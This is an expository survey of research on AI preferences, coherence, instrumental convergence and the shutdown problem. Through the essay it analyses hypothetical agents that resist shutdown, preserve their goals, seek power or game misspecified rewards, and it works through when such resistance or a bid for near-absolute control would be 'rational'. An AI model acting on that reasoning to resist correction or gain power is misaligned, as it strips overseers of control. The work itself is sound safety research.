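*Utility Engineering* reports that larger models were more averse to futures in which their own strongly held preferences had been reversed. This seems to match Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will protect their utility functions, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that it doesn't show models actively resisting such changes. A model could rank a future low in a questionnaire and do nothing to prevent it.

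In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted an average of 94.4% of the rest, so this part of *Utility Engineering* replicated well.

They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt told the model that if its work was judged the best, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. A panel of language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which was which. The researchers also compared other pairs of prompts:

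| First prompt, compared with second | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, "you are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better essays when someone urged them to, but not for the sake of an outcome they claimed to prefer. This was true even when the outcome was saving 1,000 lives, and letting the models reason before writing did not change it.

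A defender of the expected-utility model can reply that a maximiser works harder only if it believes its work will affect the outcome, and the AI models may not have believed that the sponsor would pay. They wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, which is some evidence that they did believe it. But they may instead have learned in training to be unhelpful whenever a prompt mentions harm. A better test would show the models that earlier prizes had been paid. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most capable models of the time, so their result doesn't settle whether preferences begin to motivate work in more capable models.

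Stated preferences may have more influence on actions that resemble the original questions. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, without instructing the models to act on their preferences. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Recommending one charity over another is much more like choosing between two outcomes than translating a text well is.

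The test itself could also cause this kind of mismatch. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* argues that earlier comparisons of what models report and what they do relied on broad personality traits, which predict particular actions poorly even in people. It recommends asking models whether they intend to do the specific thing being studied. This objection applies less to Zhou and Ackerman, who offered models the same kinds of outcomes the models had ranked, though a model could rank an outcome highly without intending to work for it.

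A model's past actions may predict its behavior better than its answers to questions do. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models played three games in which individual gain conflicts with the common good. Their answers to separate questions suggested more concern for others and the environment than their play did. Researchers also used a model's play in one game to estimate both its preferences and its tendency to make errors, and these estimates helped predict its play in another game.

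When we infer an agent's preferences from its actions, we can explain away any blunder by choosing which probabilities to attribute to the agent, as Bales noticed. Yamin, Tang and colleagues reduce this freedom in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They ask the model for its probabilities and its decision, then look for the utilities that best explain the decision given those probabilities.

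### Systematic and random mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "coherence" in a different sense. They ask whether a model keeps making the same mistake, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or makes different mistakes each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a repair costs $100, and two models estimate the cost many times, each giving one of two answers equally often:

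| | Estimates | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | $104 or $112 | $108 | 64 | 16 | 80 | 20% |
| Larger model | $98 or $106 | $102 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% |

The larger model's error is a quarter of the smaller one's, and its answers are no more scattered. Its error-incoherence is four times as high only because its bias has fallen. A rise in this measure therefore doesn't mean a model has become more erratic.

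Error-incoherence also has little to do with the axioms. The pizza diner who pays a cent to go round the same cycle every day has intransitive preferences, but his behavior has no variance. Conversely, a model whose goal was to fail an exam could pick a different wrong answer each time, and its mistakes would look random even though it was pursuing a single goal successfully.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually sampled at least 30 answers to each. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because models reason for longer about harder questions, but the pattern remained when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question.

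Long reasoning doesn't necessarily cause incoherence. A model may reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors on questions of every kind. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, although the rise was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

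Averaging several attempts reduces the random part of a model's error. If our larger model averaged four independent estimates of the repair, its variance would fall from 16 to 4 and its error-incoherence from 80% to 50%. Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell as expected when they combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers. They note that this method is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because the agent can't undo its first attempt before making a second.

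### Pursuing a goal over many steps

An agent that fails at a long task may lack the ability or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing a model's result with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where *R* is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model's abilities would allow. They estimate R* by testing each ability separately.

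In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and can measure the blocks any number of times with an inaccurate ruler. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's skill at measuring would allow 18 cm, and it builds towers of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring skill allows.

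Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 did not make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. The scores for how fully a model used its abilities were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from task performance, so a model can get better at a task without becoming more goal-directed in this sense.

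Another way to test whether an agent keeps pursuing its goal is to distract it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent coped well when its surroundings changed but the task stayed equally difficult, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

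These tests measure how well an agent pursues a goal that the researchers supplied, and the agent might pursue a goal of its own more steadily or less steadily. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) extends a similar idea to agents whose utility function is unknown, but its algorithms need a formal model of the agent's situation. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if that is right, researchers can compare how well two agents pursue the same stated goal.

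Agents can also behave differently each time they attempt the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports this in agents that operate a computer, even with clear instructions, and suggests that the agents choose different plans on different runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency in results from consistency in how the agent reaches them. An expected-utility maximiser that is indifferent between two routes may take either, so only unexplained variation in results counts against the expected-utility model.

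*ResearchGym* (2026) gave an agent long tasks drawn from real AI research, and its results varied. The agent beat the best existing method it had been given in only 1 of 15 runs and completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks on average. The researchers connect this unreliability to the findings of Hägele and colleagues. Success rates like this go out of date quickly, and a low one may reflect a lack of skill more than a lack of purpose. Still, none of these studies of AI systems' actions shows the steady rise in coherence that *Utility Engineering* found in stated choices.

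### Extrapolating to future systems

Whether a question is hard depends on the model answering it, so extending the trend for hard questions in *The Hot Mess of AI* may not show that advanced AI will be incoherent. If a future system finds today's hardest questions easy, the trend for easy questions may apply instead, and the system's few remaining mistakes on those questions would be more systematic. Its random mistakes would then occur mainly on problems that present models can't even attempt.

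Random failure also offers limited protection when a system can try again. If each attempt at something harmful has an independent 80% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Random failure is a better safeguard when the first failure would alert people or couldn't be undone.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, except when the training objective is badly chosen. They scored models against the right answer in their experiments. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable system may pursue it more accurately, so that bias makes up most of the error.

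*Utility Engineering* found a rise in consistency that is also hard to extrapolate. The models it compared differed in both training and size, and scores on a knowledge test don't separate the effects of the two. If the selection defence is right, coherence should increase where training penalises waste. Researchers could test this by giving the same choices, with a "no preference" option, to copies of one model from before and after reinforcement learning on long tasks. They could also check whether the later copy wastes less only on tasks like those it trained on, or also works harder for outcomes it ranks highly without having been rewarded for doing so.

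## Arguments that AI agents will seek power

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that most intelligent agents will pursue certain things, such as survival, resources and unchanged goals, because they are useful for so many ends. In Omohundro's example, even a chess-playing machine would have a use for money, because it could buy more computers and examine more positions. Many warnings of catastrophe from advanced AI rely on the thesis, because it would let us forecast what a system will do while knowing almost nothing about its goals.

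### The informal argument

Omohundro and Bostrom argue for the thesis in roughly four steps:

1. An AI system could have almost any final goal, because intelligence doesn't determine what an agent wants. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
2. For most final goals, and in most situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it stays in operation, keeps the same goal and gains resources.
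3. An intelligent agent does whatever gives its goal the best chance.
4. Many intelligent agents will therefore try to survive, keep their goals and gain resources.

The expected-utility model supports the third step. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, derives the pursuit of resources directly from maximising expected utility.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the second step is much easier to establish than the fourth. The second concerns what would help achieve a goal, while the fourth concerns what agents will do, which also depends on their other goals. Thorstad could use the money in a bank, but he wouldn't rob one even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger conclusion, that many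 agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly observe that states seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they place some value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

How far an expected-utility maximiser would go to gain power depends on the shape of its utility function. Suppose a system assigns −1,000 to disempowering humanity and 1 to each star it controls. If it could gain 2,000 stars by disempowering humanity, it would do so. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping". The axioms of expected-utility theory also allow a function in which the total value of stars levels off at 500, and then no number of stars would outweigh the −1,000.

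### Counting end states

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced "most goals" with something we can count. Suppose a household robot's owner plans to switch it off this evening. In the morning, the robot can disable its off switch or leave it alone. It then chooses to spend the day in the kitchen, the hall or the garden. In the evening, if the switch still works, the owner puts the robot in a cupboard and switches it off. Otherwise, the robot stays where it is.

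The robot can end up in four states: on in the kitchen, on in the hall, on in the garden, or off in the cupboard. Suppose it cares only about its long-run average reward, so only the end state matters. We don't know its rewards, so we draw one for each end state, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to get the highest reward, so disabling the switch is best in three quarters of the draws.

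The theorem starts from any reward function, without requiring independent draws, and considers every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. If the rewards are 10, 5, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. The cupboard gets the 10 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action when at least as many of these reassignments favour it as favour the alternative. They prove this for actions that keep more options open, provided that we can relabel the states so that the options after such an action include all the options after the alternative.

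These results apply to agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, and whose rewards depend on the state they are in. The shutdown result also requires the agent to be patient. If our robot cared only about its very next state, it would compare just two states, "switch disabled" and "switch left alone", so half the draws would favour each. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

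They define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can get starting from *s*, R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future reward, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the robot with a disabled off switch has a power of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three draws. Once the robot is off, its power is 1/2, the average value of a single draw.

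The action that gives an agent more power in this sense isn't always the best one. Suppose a patient robot can enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, or take a shortcut that leads to only two of them but gets there sooner. It earns no reward on the way. The corridor gives it a power of 3/4 and the shortcut 2/3, but the corridor is best only when the third room has the highest reward, which happens in one third of the draws. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that this can happen with an example that has the same figures.

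### Counting whole histories

Now suppose the household robot's utility depends on everything that happens during the day. Spending the day in the kitchen before going into the cupboard is then a different outcome from spending it in the garden first:

| | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Share of draws that favour disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| End states | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Whole histories | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |

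If we draw a utility at random for each of the six histories, the best history is as likely to include a working switch as a disabled one. The theorem gives the same result if we treat each history as a state, because the options that follow one action are then a relabelled copy of those that follow the other. Neither action can therefore be best under more reassignments of the utilities than the other.

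The numbers of histories are equal because the example ends that evening. If a robot with a disabled switch could choose a room again the next day, it would have 3 · 3 = 9 possible histories, compared with three for a robot in the cupboard, and three quarters of the draws would again favour disabling the switch. To keep the numbers equal over a longer period, we would have to treat the switched-off robot's histories as different whenever it computes different instructions, even though it can't carry them out. This is an odd way to describe what a robot cares about, but the axioms allow it. History-based utility can therefore remove the asymmetry only if shutdown doesn't reduce the number of histories the agent can choose from.

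History-based goals, like the twitching robot's, can fit any behaviour, so it doesn't follow that half of all AI systems with such goals will accept shutdown. A robot that wants never to disobey its owner and one that wants to spend every day in the garden both have history-based goals, but the first leaves its off switch alone and the second has a reason to disable it.

### Agents that do not maximise

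Three years after the original result, Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that much of it doesn't require agents to maximise anything. In their main example, the video-game character Pac-Man can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders, and we can count how many make survival more likely than death under different decision rules:

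| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random, favouring higher utilities exponentially | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose at random among all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

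An agent that always chooses the *worst* outcome avoids the ghost as often as one that always chooses the best, because the agent stays alive in two of the three outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar result for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. If the larger set of options contains *n* copies of the smaller one, at least *n* times as many assignments of utility favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

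The rules in this theorem still use utilities, but the condition that Turner and Tadepalli call "retargetability" is defined without them. A decision procedure is retargetable if, whenever its settings lead to the smaller set of outcomes, we can rearrange them so that they lead to the larger set. Suppose a dial goes from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man runs into the ghost on 1 and survives on the other five numbers. This procedure is retargetable, and most of its settings lead to survival. A rule that always chooses the ghost isn't retargetable, because no setting changes the result.

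A training method can be retargetable too, with the reward as its setting. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game about exploring rooms and collecting treasure. An early learning algorithm called DQN never left the first room, so no change to the reward could make it fetch a sword from another room. Suppose a better algorithm can explore four rooms, and the first contains only a key. If it stays there because the key is worth more than the sword, swapping their values will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since developers want systems they can train for many tasks.

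The argument still depends on what we retarget. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* starts with five possible actions. Suppose every action except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If we assign rewards to results, most assignments favour climbing down, because a living player can reach more results. But if we assign rewards to the first action itself, only one assignment in five favours climbing down, so most lead to death. So although the argument doesn't require maximisation, it does require a system whose settings concern the results of actions rather than the actions themselves.

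### Whether the counts describe real agents

A count of possible reward functions can help predict what AI systems will do only if we connect it with how they acquire their goals. Thorstad imagines a man who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these acts at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, 18 would make him a criminal. But he doesn't help her by luck, because his upbringing and moral learning could not easily have produced the rearranged values. Likewise, many rearrangements of a robot's rewards may favour disabling its off switch even though its training was never likely to produce any of them.

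Turner and colleagues partly accept this point. They say that we should rely on the count when we have no other information, but that we do have some, because designers try to specify good rewards. They add that good rewards may still be hard to specify. The case for danger then rests on evidence about training rather than on the count. Elstner says in a forum discussion that Turner's theorems concern a selection from an ensemble of agents, although later work by Victoria Krakovna concerns individual trained agents more directly.

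Thorstad's "Dreamland" example casts doubt on the counting itself. In it, instead of going into the cupboard, our robot can enter a network of nine harmless states where it counts sheep, moving freely among them but never leaving. Nine end states are now in Dreamland and three are outside it, so three quarters of the draws favour Dreamland. If we trust this count, we can make AI systems safe by adding enough harmless states like these. We might reply that a clever system would treat the nine states as one, but then we have abandoned the kind of counting that predicted it would avoid shutdown.

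The best reply is to count only differences that matter to the goals we are worried about. A system with goals for the outside world would be indifferent between nine ways of counting sheep, since they all leave that world the same. Staying active, however, would let it change the world in many ways. This restores the original count, but it assumes that the system's goals concern the outside world, which the theorem doesn't establish.

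Thorstad's remaining objection is that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity. A system could keep itself running to save the whales. Turner and colleagues' definition of power covers anything that helps an agent achieve its goals, so a theorem about power can't show whether those goals are harmful. Proving their conjecture about resources would fill part of this gap, but we would still need to know how many resources an agent would seek.

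In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow investigates what follows if we select an agent's desires at random and assume standard expected-utility theory. He finds some biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the same desires. To illustrate the first, suppose that if our robot accepts shutdown, its owner is equally likely to sell, store or scrap it, and that we draw utilities evenly between 0 and 1. Disabling the switch gives the robot the best of three draws, while shutdown gives it the average of three others. Disabling is then better in 5/6 of cases, compared with 3/4 when shutdown leads to one known state.

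According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that agents may tend to keep their options open, but doubts that this would lead them to disempower people. An agent that got rid of people would lose some options because it would have fewer others to interact with. Several biases can affect the same decision, and in the discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow said he had no idea which would have the strongest effect in a particular case.

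A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that AI systems won't have randomly selected desires. Developers will train them to complete long and difficult projects, for which money and computing power are useful. Gallow says that anyone who disagrees with him should question how he assigns probabilities to desires, as this reply does. But the reply makes instrumental convergence a claim about the goals that training produces, rather than about almost all possible goals.

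### When more power is better by default

In *Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence* (2024), Sharadin questions the idea that resources "promote" most goals. He argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what promoting a goal is, and that the existing accounts don't support its conclusion. On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than some alternative would, so whether it does depends on the alternative chosen. Building a data centre might make a chess machine more likely to win than doing nothing would, but less likely than studying its opponent's games would. Sharadin also considers accounts on which an action promotes a goal by fitting it in some way, and concludes that accepting either kind of account would undermine Bostrom's argument.

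An expected-utility maximiser doesn't need a concept of promotion, because it only compares the options it has. If a chess machine can either build a data centre or study its opponent, it chooses whichever has the higher expected utility. This reasoning works only if the agent fits the expected-utility model, so an argument for power-seeking that relies on it makes a substantive assumption about the agent.

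Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes this approach, and calls expected-utility maximisation "undeniably a substantive assumption". He is sceptical of the claim that exploitation will force AI systems to satisfy it. His agents have randomly generated utilities, with no bias towards any outcome and some chance of every pattern of utilities, but they always care about *something*. For him, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Whether agents will seek power by default depends on what "wider" means:

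- The new range includes everything in the old one and more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the new range than the old, but might not care about the additions.
- The new range extends the old one in every direction. Any agent that cares which outcome occurs will then choose the new range.
- The new range includes a relabelled copy of the old one and more. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the new range, but it need not be *more* likely to.

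To see how the second works, suppose three outcomes are equally likely, and an all-purpose resource would let an agent raise the probability of its favorite to 1/2. If the agent values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, the resource increases its expected utility from 1/3 to 1/2. To get the resource, it would accept any risk below 1/3 of an outcome worth 0.

Tarsney shows why a relabelled copy isn't enough with this choice:

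| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down gives the agent two lotteries to choose from, and one of them becomes the "up" lottery if we swap outcomes 1 and 2. But the agent will go up whenever it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down whenever it has the opposite preference. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to go down.

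Gallow has complained that some definitions of power guarantee that it is useful, which makes the thesis uninteresting. Tarsney answers that his results also imply that agents will make sacrifices or take risks to get power, and that the results apply to more specific aims, such as survival and gaining information. If an agent could stay alive and do nothing, with the same results as if it were dead, then by surviving it would keep every lottery available to it in death and usually gain others. Free information also never removes a lottery, since the agent can ignore what it learns. The case for resources is weaker, because few resources are useful for every possible end.

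Tarsney grants that most real choices involve trade-offs. A system that seizes a data centre gains computers but may lose the trust of people who would have helped it. He concludes that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, and that this limits what we can predict from the thesis.

The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. Suppose an agent that takes control of everything could secure its favourite outcome, worth 1. If an attempt has a 90% chance of success and failure is worth 0, it is worth 0.9. The agent will prefer the attempt to any alternative worth less than 0.9, whatever its favourite outcome is. If the chance of success is only 10%, most agents with something to lose will prefer to leave things as they are. This calculation assumes that the agent doesn't mind how it gets its favourite outcome. A system with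 an absolute constraint against seizing control would refuse at any odds.

### Keeping the same goals

Omohundro argues that agents will protect their goals because an agent that stops wanting something will stop working for it, and so is less likely to get it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan and colleagues, examines this argument formally. It distinguishes agents that can change their future policy from agents that can change their future utility function, and shows that some dangers arise only for the latter.

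Suppose a delivery robot values each parcel it delivers at 1 and delivers ten a day. Someone offers to change its utility function so that it values each hour of waiting at 1 instead. After the change, it would wait for 24 hours a day and deliver nothing. For the robot to refuse, three conditions have to hold:

| Condition | If it holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The robot foresees that the change will alter its later actions | It compares ten parcels a day with none and refuses | It expects ten parcels either way and may accept for a small reward |
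| It judges the future by its present utility function | It values a day of waiting at 0 and refuses | It values a day of waiting at 24 and accepts |
| It cares about what happens after the change | It counts the lost parcels and refuses | It has no reason to refuse |

None of these three conditions follows from the axioms alone, but people who use the model usually assume all three. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent won't modify its utility function if it evaluates changes by its current function and makes only those that function rates as strictly better than no change.

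*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Instrumental rationality only requires it to take the means to the goals it currently has. When our robot abandons its goal of delivering parcels, it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. A commenter on the paper replies that AI systems may well judge all future states by their present values, as people roughly do, and that developers have no good plan for building very useful systems that don't. This reply is enough to support a forecast that such systems will tend to keep their goals. But it concedes that goal preservation comes from how a system evaluates the future, which developers might be able to change, rather than from rationality itself.

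### Evidence from trained systems

A trained system might seek power even if it fits no decision theory. It might have learned from human writing that ambitious characters take control, or its developers might have rewarded it for acquiring resources in a simulated business. Supporting this possibility requires evidence about training and behaviour; a theorem about random utility functions is neither necessary nor sufficient.

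Some of the evidence concerns rewards that don't match what developers want. Thorstad cites a system that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's upper side. It learned to stand the red block on end and then let it fall. Other evidence concerns goals that developers rewarded only by accident. A system trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake, and when keys were plentiful, it ignored the chests. Another learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where there were many, and caused deforestation in new surroundings.

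These mistakes show that training can produce goals nobody intended. None of them involves a system trying to control people, and Thorstad points out that many come from very simple systems. He thinks language models are less prone to such errors because they understand moral reasons and ordinary instructions. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a system can explain why an action is wrong without being disposed to avoid it. A better test would give a system real opportunities to gain access or resources beyond what its task requires, and vary how much these would help with the task. If it took them only when they helped, it would be treating power as a means. If it took them even when they didn't, instrumental convergence would be a poor explanation of its behaviour, although the system might be just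 as dangerous.

### The assumptions behind each argument

| Argument | Assumption it uses | If we drop the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro and Bostrom's informal argument | Agents reliably do what gives their final goal the best chance | Power may still be useful for most goals, but agents need not pursue it |
| Turner and colleagues' count of end states | Rewards depend on states, and the agent cares about the long run | With equally many histories after each action, or with concern only for the next state, the asymmetry in the robot example disappears |
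| Turner and colleagues' count, used as a forecast | Training could easily have produced the rearranged rewards | The theorem remains true but says little about a particular system |
| Turner and Tadepalli's extension | Changing a system's settings can redirect it from one result to another | A system that always makes the same choice has no such tendency; maximisation is not needed |
| Tarsney's results on wider ranges of lotteries | Agents maximise expected utility | His proofs no longer apply, though other decision rules may give similar results |
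| Pursuit of near-absolute power | Success is likely, and the agent doesn't mind how it gets its favourite outcome | Goals that are nearly satisfied already, or an absolute constraint, can make the agent decline |
| Preservation of goals | The agent foresees the effects of a change, judges them by its present utility function and cares about the later results | It may accept new goals |
| Evidence from trained systems | Behaviour in tests carries over to more capable systems and new situations | The tests describe only the systems and situations that researchers studied |

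## Arguments about shutting AI agents down

The arguments in the last section suggest that many AI systems would try to stop us from switching them off, which challenges a common reason for doubting that AI is very dangerous. Whether anyone can build a useful system that wouldn't resist shutdown depends partly on what we assume about its preferences. Few designs look possible if the system must satisfy all four axioms and pursue a goal it already knows, but others become available if we drop completeness or continuity, or make the system uncertain about its goal.

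Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, asks for an agent that:

- shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button
- doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button
- otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The hard part is meeting all three requirements at once. A program that does nothing would never interfere with its shutdown button, but nobody would want it. An agent that wanted to be shut down would also be a problem, because it could behave badly to make people press the button.

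### Why complete preferences leave a knife edge

In 2024, Thornley published theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown button. Such an agent can leave the button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or press it itself. His first theorem is that if the agent prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing. If it prefers what it expects to get with the button pressed, it will press it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the six conditions that the proof requires:

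- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two lotteries.
- It doesn't mind shifts of probability between lotteries it is indifferent between.
- It predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards from them.
- It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

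This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between the two results, but the second theorem shows that such agents are rare if preferences are complete. Suppose an AI system cares only about making paperclips and is indifferent between a one-day run that makes five and a two-day run that makes five. It would prefer the two-day run if that run made six, because improving one of two equally good options makes it the better one, and it would prefer the one-day run if the two-day run made only four. A useful system has to distinguish between many two-day runs that make different numbers of paperclips, and it can be indifferent between a given one-day run and at most one of them. In nearly every other case, the system has a reason to interfere with its shutdown button.

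Making the system impatient doesn't help. If paperclips made on the second day counted for half as much, the balance would come at a different number, but still at only one.

One proposal, called utility indifference, tries to keep the agent indifferent between continuing and shutting down. Whenever the value of continuing changes, the agent's utility function is corrected so that shutting down has the same value. If continuing would make nine paperclips and shutting down would leave it with five, it gets four extra units of utility for shutting down. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that this agent would act as though shutdown were impossible, so it would have no reason to keep its shutdown button working. Another proposal gives the agent a preference for shutting down after a fixed time. Thornley and colleagues call this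 helpful, but doubt that any period is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up completeness instead. His agents satisfy a condition he calls "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST, where a trajectory is a possible run of the agent from start to shutdown. With two possible lengths, the paperclip maker's options might be:

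| | One-day runs | Two-day runs |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 6 paperclips | 1,000 paperclips |
| Worse | 5 paperclips | 5 paperclips |

The agent prefers the better run within each column, but it has no preference between any run in one column and any run in the other. No number of paperclips can make it prefer the longer run, whereas enough cash would produce a preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

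Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. If the agent could choose any run in the table, it would therefore choose at random between six paperclips in one day and 1,000 in two days.

Thornley replies to the worry that such an agent would resist shutdown half the time by saying that real actions don't guarantee a particular lifespan. If the agent resists, it might still have a 1% chance of shutting down on the first day, and if it doesn't, it might have a 1% chance of lasting until the second. Both actions are then lotteries over the same two lifespans, and the agent can prefer one to the other. He argues that any competent agent will see its choices this way, because an agent that gave some lifespan a probability of zero could never change its mind, whatever evidence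 it saw, and would bet everything it had against that lifespan for no gain.

### When the time of shutdown is uncertain

Neutrality governs these lotteries. Under this principle, the agent never gives anything up to make one length of run more likely than another. Thornley derives it from POST and some further conditions that he expects competent agents to satisfy. The main one is that an agent won't give anything up to change the chances of outcomes it has no preference between. If an ice-cream shop lets a wheel choose your flavour, and you have no preference between any of the flavours on it, you wouldn't pay the owner a dollar to make mint more likely. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lengths won't give up paperclips to change its chances of each.

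In his main example, a paperclip maker knows that people want to shut it down. Resisting would cost it one paperclip but give it a good chance of working for a second day:

| | Shutdown after day 1 | Shutdown after day 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

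An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent instead compares its options separately for each length the run could have. Whether the run lasts one day or two, the agent makes one more paperclip by allowing shutdown than by resisting, so it allows shutdown. This works even if the agent's goals aren't good, provided it loses something by resisting. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, because resistance takes time and energy that it could use to make paperclips.

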